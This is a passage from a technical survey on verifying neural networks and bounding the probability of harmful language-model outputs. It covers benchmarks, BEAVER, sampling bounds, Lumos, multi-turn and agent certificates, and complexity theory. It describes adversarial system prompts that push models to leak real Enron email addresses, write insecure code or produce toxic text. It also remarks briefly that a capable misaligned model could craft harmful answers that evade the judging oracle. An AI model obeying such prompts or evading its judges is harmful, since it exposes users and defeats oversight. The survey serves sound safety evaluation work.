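Marco Casadio and colleagues built the competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, from questions in which a user asks whether a chatbot is a robot and from medical queries that a chatbot should treat with care. They generated variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another network, Sentence-BERT, turned the variants into vectors, and the benchmark represents each vector with 30 numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give the right answer throughout the smallest box that contains all the variants of one sentence.

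This ties the region to actual sentences, unlike a ball around a vector. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and refuting 662. The refutations are hard to interpret because a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and nobody knows whether any sentence produces them. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and the variants of one sentence occupy only a handful of points in it. The proofs are also limited, since a paraphrase the designers did not think of may lie outside the box.

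Listing the permitted replacements avoids the geometry. A specification might allow "film" to become "movie" or "picture" and require the verdict to stay the same for every combination of replacements. The set of sentences to check is finite and exact, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A 20-word sentence with five alternatives for each word has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions.

For a single attention head, Ataei shows that an exact answer does not require trying them all. The reasoning resembles the argument for softmax. Fix the word that supplies the query, so that every option for every other word has a known score s and a known value h. To test whether the average can exceed some number ρ, choose for each word the option with the largest

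e^s (h − ρ)

and add up the results. The average can exceed ρ exactly when the sum is positive. Each word's choice is independent of the others, so one test needs at most 120 evaluations, and a search over ρ, repeated for the six options of the query word, finds the worst case.

In a complete transformer, this works only for the first layer. From the second layer on, each vector combines information from the whole sentence, so one word's options depend on how the other words were changed.

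Whoever writes a list of allowed replacements has to consider context, because "chilly" can replace "cold" in "a cold day" but not in "I have a cold". Such lists also do not cover inserting or deleting words, and inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Designers could agree on a rough stand-in for "looks the same" in images, but choosing a list or a box for text requires a judgement about meaning, and how relevant a proof is depends on that judgement.

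### Image generators

Image generators have the reverse problem, because their inputs are easy to describe but it is hard to state what the picture should show. The competition's road-scene generators are conditional GANs, which take an instruction as well as random numbers. The instruction is the requested distance to the vehicle, and four random numbers control the surroundings. The pictures measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The second network, which estimates the distance, is the GAN's own discriminator. A query lets all five inputs vary over small ranges and requires the estimate to stay within a slightly larger range around the requested distance.

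The eight networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain a vision transformer. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each settled 20 of the 21 instances, PyRAT settled 19 and NeuralSAT 16, but NNV, CORA and n2v proved none. These networks were easier to verify than the vision transformer classifiers, despite being up to several hundred times larger. The likely reason is that only five inputs vary here, so a verifier can divide their ranges into small pieces, while the classifiers have 3,072 varying inputs.

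The discriminator is a questionable check on the generator, because the generator was trained to produce pictures that score well with this discriminator. If the discriminator estimates distance from the brightness of the road instead of the size of the car, the generator may have learned to adjust the brightness. The two networks would then agree on a distance that a person looking at the picture would dispute. A separately trained network would be a more independent check. The discriminator also estimates whether a picture is real or generated, but the property doesn't use this output, so a smudge with the right estimated distance would pass. Counterexamples are also ambiguous, because either network may have caused the error.

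Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and apply one network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. None of the competition's benchmarks is of this kind. Because the network runs repeatedly, like a controller in a loop, error would accumulate as it does in reachability analysis. If the bounds widened by 20 per cent at each of 50 steps, they would end up about 9,100 times as wide. The starting noise also has thousands of numbers instead of four, which rules out dividing the input range into pieces. Versions trained to finish in a few steps would be more promising targets. The specification would be no easier to write, because checking an image against a request such as "a dog on a beach" requires a judge at least as much as checking a distance does.

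### Proofs that use the network's structure

Bound propagation treats a transformer as a list of operations and doesn't require understanding what the network has learned. An alternative is to start by working out how the network computes its answers. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with small transformers that had learned to output the largest number in a short list.

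The simplest way to prove how often a network finds the largest number in a list is to run it on every possible list. This is feasible for four numbers from 0 to 63, which form about 16.8 million lists, but each additional number multiplies the total by 64. The networks studied attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can establish these two facts from the weights by examining pairs or triples of numbers, and can then conclude that the network answers correctly on a certain share of all lists. The result is a guarantee about accuracy rather than robustness around one input.

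Gross and colleagues built 102 such proof strategies and applied them to networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. The obstacle was that trained weights never match the idealised mechanism exactly, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof can exploit. A short proof has to assume the worst about each deviation and add them up, which loosens the guarantee in much the same way that Ataei finds in bound propagation. The task, finding the largest of a few numbers, also has a known right answer, and nobody has a comparable account of everything a chatbot does.

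*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) instead translates the transformer into a simpler kind of machine, a weighted automaton, which assigns a number to every string of symbols. Each symbol has a fixed matrix. The automaton multiplies a starting vector by the matrices of the string's symbols in order, then combines the result with a final vector. Exact algorithms for comparing, combining and minimising such machines have existed for decades.

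The translation applies to a transformer with a single attention layer and has two stages. The first rewrites attention as a process that reads one word at a time. For a fixed query, the process stores only the total weight and the average value so far, and updates both with each new word. As printed, the construction divides by the total weight twice. With one word, attention must return that word's value v, but the formula returns v divided by the word's weight e^s. Removing the last division fixes this. A more serious restriction is that the query comes from the last word, so the process needs that word before it can start. One could run a separate copy for every possible last word and select the right one at the end, but a normal vocabulary would require tens of thousands of copies.

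The second stage builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, up to a length θ. Each entry is the model's output on the beginning and ending joined together. A classical theorem says that a weighted automaton with r states can compute a function exactly when the unlimited version of this table has rank r or less, meaning that r suitably chosen rows suffice to build all the others. Agarwal and colleagues approximate the table by one of low rank and read the automaton's matrices off the result. If the approximation differs from the table by at most η, the automaton's output on any string of up to θ symbols differs from the model's by at most

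C · η,

where C grows polynomially with θ, the size of the vocabulary and r. They do not show that a small r gives a small η for trained transformers.

The table's size limits the method. With the 26 letters of the alphabet and θ = 3, the table has 18,279 rows and as many columns, which a computer can manage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 2.5 billion rows and 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required kept them from trying the method on a real transformer. Even when the table is manageable, filling it in means running the model on every string of up to 2θ symbols, and those outputs are enough to check a property of those strings without the automaton. The automaton would be worth building if it also predicted the model's behaviour on longer strings, but the error bound covers only strings of up to θ symbols.

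## What can be proved about the text a language model will produce?

A language model does not settle on one response to a prompt. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability μ of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

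μ(t₁t₂…tₙ) = P(t₁ | prompt) · P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | prompt, t₁…tₙ₋₁).

This rules out specifications of the form "no response ever does this". The model computes the probabilities with softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so every string of tokens has some chance of appearing. If even one string breaks the property, the specification is false before anyone looks at the weights. Models differ in how likely the bad responses are, so the quantity to bound is

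P = the sum of μ(s) over all finished responses s that pass the test.

The test, which researchers call an oracle, is a fixed, deterministic procedure that reads a finished response and accepts or rejects it. It can be a search for forbidden words, a pattern matcher for insecure code or another neural network.

### Adding up the responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) presents a verifier that computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on P for one prompt. The verifier stores the sequences it has explored in a tree called a token trie. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds a token. The ends of the branches form the frontier, which consists of finished responses that pass, finished responses that fail, and unresolved sequences.

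BEAVER repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved sequence. If the sequence is a finished response, the oracle classifies it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model on it once to get the probability of every possible next token, then adds the extended sequences to the frontier.

Suppose someone asks a model for a command that lists the files in a folder, and the oracle rejects any response containing `rm`, the command that deletes files.

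| Sequence taken | Probability | Result | Passing | Failing | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1.00 | `ls` 0.70, `rm` 0.20, other tokens 0.10 in all | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `ls` | 0.70 | response ends 0.55, continues 0.15 in all | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `ls`, end | 0.55 | passes | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| `rm` | 0.20 | response ends 0.15, continues 0.05 in all | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| `rm`, end | 0.15 | fails | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

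The probabilities on the frontier always add up to 1. If every unresolved sequence eventually fails, P is 0.55, and if every one passes, P is 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85, so P must lie between these bounds. The model therefore cannot meet a requirement to pass at least 90 per cent of the time, however the remaining 0.30 turns out. It does meet a requirement of 50 per cent, but whether it meets one of 70 per cent is still unknown.

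Later tokens cannot undo an `rm`, so BEAVER can count the whole 0.20 as failing as soon as that token appears, which lowers the upper bound to 0.80.

The method is a form of branch and bound in which the cases are beginnings of responses. It uses the model's probabilities but not the calculations behind them, so the loose bounds that attention causes don't affect it. But it has to run the model once for every sequence it extends. The bounds are also only as exact as the probabilities the software returns, which is another example of the implementation gap. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated runs on 300 prompts with the same settings, three to six verdicts changed because the computed probabilities varied slightly.

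### Why take the most probable sequence first?

BEAVER stops when no unresolved sequence is more probable than a chosen tolerance ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that extends one sequence per run of the model can get there in fewer runs:

1. Adding a token never makes a sequence more probable. If a sequence is above ε, all its beginnings are too.
2. A verifier that has not extended some unfinished sequence above ε still has that sequence, or one of its beginnings, on the frontier. It therefore has to extend them all.
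3. BEAVER takes sequences in order of probability, so it extends exactly these and then stops.

Fewer than 1/ε sequences of any given length can have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and responses of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs, and in the experiments it averaged between 500 and 1,200.

Reaching the tolerance in the theorem may still leave a requirement undecided. Thousands of sequences can each have a probability below ε but together hold a large share of the total. On one set of 300 prompts, BEAVER left 143 undecided. A rule that favours parts of the tree where violations have already been found reduced this to 122, but took 30 per cent more runs.

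### What BEAVER found

The experiments cover five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with an adversarial system prompt, a set of instructions that pushes the model to misbehave. There are three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The model completes an email address. The oracle rejects any response containing one of 3,294 real addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron.
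- **Secure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program just before a line known to be insecure. The oracle looks for 64 insecure patterns, because security in general is undecidable.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a provocative sentence. The oracle is Detoxify, a neural network that scores text for toxicity.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if P is below 0.9 and safe otherwise. Each cell shows how many of the 300 prompts BEAVER certified as risky, how many it certified as safe and how many it left undecided.

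| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the longer tasks. Compared with a verifier that samples responses at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, it certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on secure code. On privacy the two were about equal, but the sampling verifier ran the model 13 times as often. It runs the model for every token of every response, including repeated responses that add nothing to its total.

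### Long responses and different sampling settings

The responses in these experiments had at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. Even if a model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole response falls below 0.001 after 66 tokens. A page of text is far less probable, so nearly everything stays unresolved at any computationally feasible tolerance. BEAVER can still prove a prompt risky if the violations come early, but it has to follow responses to the end to prove a prompt safe.

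BEAVER can fail to certify harmless text. Wadhwa and colleagues tested it on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, by sampling the reasoning and then running BEAVER on the answer that follows. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request 301 times. BEAVER certified only one of the answers that followed as safe and reached no verdict on 291, because a refusal can be worded in many ways and each wording is improbable.

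Changing the sampling settings changes the distribution of the model's outputs. Many services lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, or discard unlikely tokens. When Qwen3-4B always chose the most probable token, 163 of the 300 secure-code verdicts changed. The number of risky prompts fell from 103 to 85, the number of safe ones rose from 53 to 215, and none remained undecided. BEAVER can verify such a distribution directly, usually with less computation, but only if the settings are known. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose their own settings and remove filters or any program that forces the output into a permitted form.

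### How much can a sample of answers prove?

People who can only read a model's answers can still bound its failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a statistical method from 1934, excludes every rate at which the observed result would be too unlikely. At 95 per cent confidence it allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, so the upper limit after n trials without a failure is

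p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a model's responses to a single prompt. If a model passes all 300 trials, the limit is 0.0122, so it may still fail about 12,000 times in a million conversations. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 369,000 trials without a failure.

Frequent failures are much easier to establish. If a model fails two trials out of two, the lower limit on its failure rate is 0.025^(1/2), or 15.8 per cent. Gemma-3-12B has at least a 68 per cent probability of giving a toxic response to an average prompt in the toxicity task, and BEAVER's budget for one prompt is enough to generate 78 complete responses. BEAVER's factor of 7.6 is its advantage over sampling that has to be certain. A tester content with 95 per cent confidence could have reached most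 of the same verdicts with a small part of BEAVER's budget.

The interval can also cover a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts for each task at random and counted how many BEAVER certified as risky. The verdict on each prompt is certain, and the step from 300 prompts to the whole distribution has 95 per cent confidence. On privacy, at least 42 per cent of the adversarial contexts are risky for every model, which means a chance of more than 10 per cent that the model outputs one of the Enron addresses. The lower limits range from 27 to 46 per cent on secure code and from 14 to 90 per cent on toxicity. (The paper's introduction gives 42 per cent for all three tasks, but the results support it only for privacy.)

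The meaning of such a figure depends on the distribution. All the privacy contexts are variations on one text, which tells the model that it is restoring damaged records, with up to 20 extra instructions inserted at random. The 42 per cent figure therefore gives no information about other kinds of attack or about ordinary users.

### Lumos, a language for prompt distributions

Since so much depends on the distribution, somebody has to be able to read how it was built. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for this purpose. The programmer describes possible scenarios as a graph whose nodes hold pieces of text and whose edges connect pieces that belong together. The program picks nodes at random, according to weights the programmer chooses, and turns them into a prompt. For a model that answers questions about pictures, a specification of braking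 in the rain works as follows:

1. Choose at random whether a barrier or an empty road lies ahead.
2. Add the car and the rain, and pass the scene to a driving simulator, which returns a picture.
3. Show the model the picture and ask whether the vehicle needs to stop.
4. Count the answer as correct if it is "yes" with a barrier or "no" without one.

Lumos repeats this 200 times and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval. Its semantics specifies that every run starts from the same program state, so the observations have the same distribution, and that every run uses fresh random numbers, so they are independent. The interval is valid only if both conditions hold.

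Lumos leaves the model, the simulator and the judge of the answers to be defined outside the language, just as VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves the meaning of the network file for others to define. Lumos requires all three to stay unchanged and keep no memory between runs, but it can't check that they do. If a company updated its model halfway through the 200 runs, the interval would be invalid and the program wouldn't detect it.

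Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the 95 per cent intervals for the share of correct answers.

| Question | Llava, clear | Llava, heavy rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | 58–73% | 48–63% | 76–88% | 81–91% |

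They describe Qwen2-VL's answers about right turns in the rain as a critical safety failure. The results show that the model is usually wrong, but not that it is dangerous. The road was always clear, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent. In the example they print, Qwen2-VL advised against turning because of poor visibility. Llava's result on braking in clear weather is more worrying, since one of its recorded mistakes was to call the road clear when a barrier stood in front of the car.

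Lumos can also call BEAVER, so that each observation is a pair of bounds on P instead of one answer. Chaudhary and colleagues did this for ten email requests with 50 adversarial prompts each. Averaged over the ten requests, Qwen-3 (4B) reveals a private address with a probability between 24 and 48 per cent, and Llama-3.2 (3B) between 10 and 61 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence applies to each of the ten intervals, not to their average. Testing one sampled answer per prompt gave an estimate of only 1 to 6 per cent for both models. The likely reason is that those answers came from the models' default settings, while BEAVER used the full distribution. With the same settings, both methods would have been estimating the same probability.

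### Conversations and agents

A model that behaves well at the start of a conversation may behave badly later. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that open models gave safe responses 85 to 100 per cent of the time on the first turn, but that first-turn safety did not reliably predict their later behaviour.

Multiplying safety bounds for individual turns gives a simple but weak guarantee for a whole conversation. If every turn is safe with a probability of at least p, whatever came before, then k turns are all safe with a probability of at least pᵏ. With p = 0.99 and 50 turns, the bound is only about 0.61. Any value of p is also hard to justify, because it has to hold for the worst possible history.

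*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this by grouping similar conversation states. It bounds safety within each group and during moves between groups, and models how the safety margin changes over time. In tests on six models, the observed safety was higher than the certified bound. Any correct lower bound should pass this test, even one far too low to be useful.

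Treating the whole conversation as one trial avoids multiplication. Chengxiao Wang and colleagues developed a certificate of this kind, which Chaudhary and colleagues describe and express in Lumos. It uses a graph of harmful questions, with edges between questions of similar meaning. Each trial follows a random path of, say, three questions, and the model passes if all three responses are safe. The turns can depend on each other in any way, because only different conversations need to be independent. In one version, the next question also depends on the model's response. It is further from the harmful goal if the model refuses and closer if the model complies.

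The certificate covers only users who ask questions in this way. A real attacker can argue, invent a context or refer back to something the model said earlier.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) studies agents, which are language models that use external programs called tools. It certifies upper and lower limits on how often an agent picks an appropriate tool when somebody has added distracting ones to the list. Another language model proposes the distractors over several rounds, adapting them to the agent's previous choice. In tests on four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the upper limit for each of five kinds of distraction was below the lower limit without distractors, so the distractors clearly reduced the success rate. The certificate covers only the choice of tool, but most of the harm an agent can do comes from what it does with the tool afterwards.

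### Outputs too rare to sample

A failure that occurs once in a million responses would rarely appear in a test, but a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce it about a thousand times. Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that n samples nearly always give an estimate of zero if the true probability is far below 1/n. Such an estimate can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

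*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ordinary tests miss. The researchers put 313 harmful questions to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the questions.

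Their remedy is importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's internal state that makes harmful answers more likely, draw samples from this altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the original model gives response x the probability p(x) and the altered one gives it q(x), the estimate is the average of

(p(x) / q(x)) · h(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one, with the same ratio for each answer. Among 500 samples about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, and the average is 0.0001. Plain sampling would probably have found none. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

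This is an estimate, not a bound. If the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered model seldom gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples won't reveal the error.

Nazeri and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. Like BEAVER, their method searches the tree of responses and adds up exact probabilities, but it looks for harmful responses first, using the model's internal state to guess where they are. A bad guess weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. For one request to the model Phi-4, they proved that the probability of a harmful answer is at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, while sampling with the same budget gave an upper limit of 0.28. The true value could be anywhere in between. At the lower end, a billion such requests a day would produce a harmful answer about once every 90 years.

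A tester can also estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into more likely steps. If a score rises as responses get closer to the harmful one, the tester can estimate how often the score passes a low level, then how often it passes each higher level given that it passed the one before, and multiply these estimates. Six steps with a probability of one in ten each give a combined probability of one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and proposes a way to score such estimates.

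All these figures can change greatly with the wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to trick the target. One rewording of a question about spreading hostility to foreigners raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Even an exact certificate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond to a paraphrase.

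*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest queries in a test set to forecast the worst case over many new queries. If one query in 1,000 is above some level of risk, the chance that 1,000 new queries include at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The forecast assumes that future queries will be of the same kinds as those in the test set, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those kinds.

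### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it covers | Kind of result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | one prompt | certain bounds on both sides | token probabilities |
| Search by Nazeri and colleagues | one prompt | certain lower bound on harm | token probabilities and internal state |
| Clopper-Pearson on responses | one prompt | bounds with stated confidence | answers |
| Lumos with Clopper-Pearson | a distribution of prompts or conversations | bounds with stated confidence | answers |
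| BEAVER on sampled prompts | a distribution of prompts | certain for each prompt, stated confidence overall | token probabilities |
| Importance sampling | one prompt | estimate without a guarantee | weights |

BEAVER is the best choice for short outputs, such as a command or a database field, when the model's probabilities are available. Sampling is the only practical option at present for long answers, because the computation it needs grows with the length of the response rather than the number of possible responses.

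### When the oracle is wrong

All the methods treat the oracle's verdict as the truth, but oracles produce both false positives and false negatives. One oracle used by Nazeri and colleagues rejects any answer that mentions Scapy, an ordinary software library for handling network traffic. With Detoxify, the number of prompts classed as risky depends on the cutoff. In an earlier set of 318 toxicity prompts, raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced that number for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

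The effect on a certificate is easy to calculate. Let r be the true rate of harmful responses, m the share of them that the oracle misses and f the share of harmless responses that it rejects. The rate that a verifier or a sample measures is

M = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f.

If one response in 10,000 is harmful and the oracle wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the harmless ones, M is about 1 per cent, a hundred times the true rate. When harmful responses are rare, M mostly reflects the oracle's false alarms.

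Misses are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. Since M is at least r(1 − m), the true rate is at most M/(1 − m). If 300 clean trials limit M to 1.2 per cent and the oracle misses no more than a fifth of harmful responses, the true rate is at most 1.5 per cent. But establishing that limit on m requires harmful responses from the model under test, which are hard to collect if they are rare. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful responses that evade the judge. m could then be close to 1, and r could be high even when M is low.

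## Which properties are impossible to verify, and which are only expensive?

A faster computer would help a verifier that runs out of time, but not an oracle that misjudges harmful answers. Three different obstacles can prevent people from verifying a property:

- No algorithm exists. A problem is *undecidable* if no program can answer every instance of it correctly, however long it runs.
- Every known algorithm is slow in the worst case. A program can always find the answer, but the time may grow exponentially with the size of the network.
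- Nobody has a formal statement of the property, so there is nothing to give to an algorithm.

Whether a property is impossible to verify or just takes a lot of computation can depend on small details, such as the network's numerical precision and whether its input has a maximum length.

### A logical formula written as a network

For ReLU networks the obstacle is worst-case time, and the proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, starts from a formula such as

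(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c).

In a 3-SAT formula, each bracket, or clause, joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes the whole formula true. 3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. It is also NP-complete, meaning that every other problem in NP translates into it. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore solve all of them quickly, but nobody has found one.

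To build the network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let each input vary between 0 and 1. One neuron per clause outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds:

h₁ = ReLU(c − a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

The first clause fails only when a and b are false and c is true. In that case c − a − b equals 1, and for every other combination of 0s and 1s it is zero or negative. The output y₁ = 1 − h₁ − h₂ is therefore 1 exactly when both clauses hold.

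Inputs can also be fractions, and these spoil the encoding. With a = b = c = 1/2, both neurons output 0 and y₁ is 1. The same happens for every 3-SAT formula, including contradictory ones, because three halves add up to more than the single true part that a clause needs. The network therefore needs a second output, y₂, which adds up

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all the inputs x. This expression is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1/2 in the middle and returns to 0 at x = 1, so y₂ is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The query is then for an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Here a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 is one. For a contradictory formula there is none, and a verifier that established this would have proved the contradiction.

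Edoardo Manino built the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark this way, adapting an idea from *Reluplex*. Ladner and colleagues describe it as 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v hidden neurons, as in the construction above.

Since 3-SAT problems can be translated quickly into ReLU verification problems, a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT fast. A claim that a counterexample exists can be checked quickly if it comes with a list of which neurons are active, because linear programming can then find the input. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete, and proving that none exists is co-NP-complete.

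*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) defines the reachability problem for conditions that are lists of linear inequalities. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the problem stays NP-hard even if each weight and bias can only be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Vehicle rejects specifications that mix "for every" with "there is". These may be harder to verify, and the paper leaves their exact complexity open.

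### Why large networks can still be easy

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, which need not resemble the ones people train. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. If a neuron's input is 3 for the original photograph and the permitted changes move it by at most 0.2, the input stays positive and the verifier never has to split on that neuron. In the SAT encoding, however, each network input covers its whole range, and c + v of the c + 2v neurons are unstable, meaning their inputs can be positive or negative (five of the eight in the example).

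Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen exploit this difference in a benchmark called ReluSplitter. Their program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. For example, if z always lies between 2 and 4, ReLU(z) is stable and equals z. The expression

ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z) + 3

also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable. So the difficulty depends on how the weights express a function as well as on the function itself.

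The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. Each neuron in a single hidden layer divides the input space in two, and the network is linear within each of the resulting regions. With 100 neurons there are 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable sign patterns, but a network with two inputs can produce at most 5,051 of them, because 100 lines cut a plane into at most that many regions. With ten inputs the limit is about 2 × 10¹³. This helps explain why five tools solved every instance of the benchmark with 67 million parameters and two inputs.

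Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that deciding whether a ReLU network ever gives a positive output is NP-hard even with one input, if the network can be arbitrarily deep. A deep network can extract the binary digits of a number one after another, so a single input can encode a list of true and false values.

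### What the refuted hypothesis changes

NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm has to be. For sharper statements, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm decides a formula with n variables and m clauses in time

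(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model found. Both come with proofs in Lean.

3-SAT and ReLU verification are both still NP-complete because the translations between problems remain valid. The new running time also grows faster than any polynomial. If we ignore the hidden constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent for n = 2⁶⁴ variables is still three quarters of n.

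The finer lower bounds that assumed ETH have lost their support. For ReLU networks, Froese and colleagues had derived several in a version of their paper dated September 2026, weeks before the refutation. Let d be the number of inputs, ℓ the number of layers and n the number of hidden neurons:

- With a fixed number of layers, verification takes at least n^Ω(d) steps, so the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs.
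- With a fixed number of inputs, it takes at least n^Ω(ℓ) steps.
- Going through all the linear regions, which takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, is therefore essentially the best possible method.

An algorithm whose exponent grew like √d instead of d would be much faster. With 1,000 neurons and five inputs, 1,000⁵ is 10¹⁵, while 1,000^√5 is about five million. ETH previously ruled out such an algorithm, but whether one exists is now an open question.

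The SAT encoding no longer supports a similar bound either. Hard formulas need only a fixed number of clauses per variable, so the network grows in proportion to the formula. Given this, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) implied that verification takes time exponential in the number of neurons.

The reductions behind these results hold even if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Froese and colleagues translate the search for a clique, a group of k points in a graph that are all connected to each other, into a network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. A much faster verifier for networks with few inputs would therefore give a much faster way to find cliques. ETH is the assumption used to argue that no such method exists.

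Froese and colleagues also prove hardness results that don't assume ETH, including NP-hardness and W-hardness. W-hardness is evidence against algorithms in which the number of inputs affects only a multiplying factor in the running time and not the exponent of n. This evidence relies on an assumption that ETH implies but that may hold even if ETH is false.

None of this speeds up a verifier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method used in today's practical SAT solvers.

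### Recurrent networks

The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs and layers. A recurrent network instead reads a sequence one item at a time and carries numbers from each step to the next, so it can run for any number of steps. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory.

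A neural network can store a stack in the digits of a single number. For example, 0.12 can represent a stack with 1 on top and 2 below it. To put another 2 on top, the network adds 2 and divides by 10, which gives 0.212. To remove it, the network multiplies by 10 and subtracts 2. Two such stacks can serve as a Turing machine's tape, and neurons can carry out all these steps.

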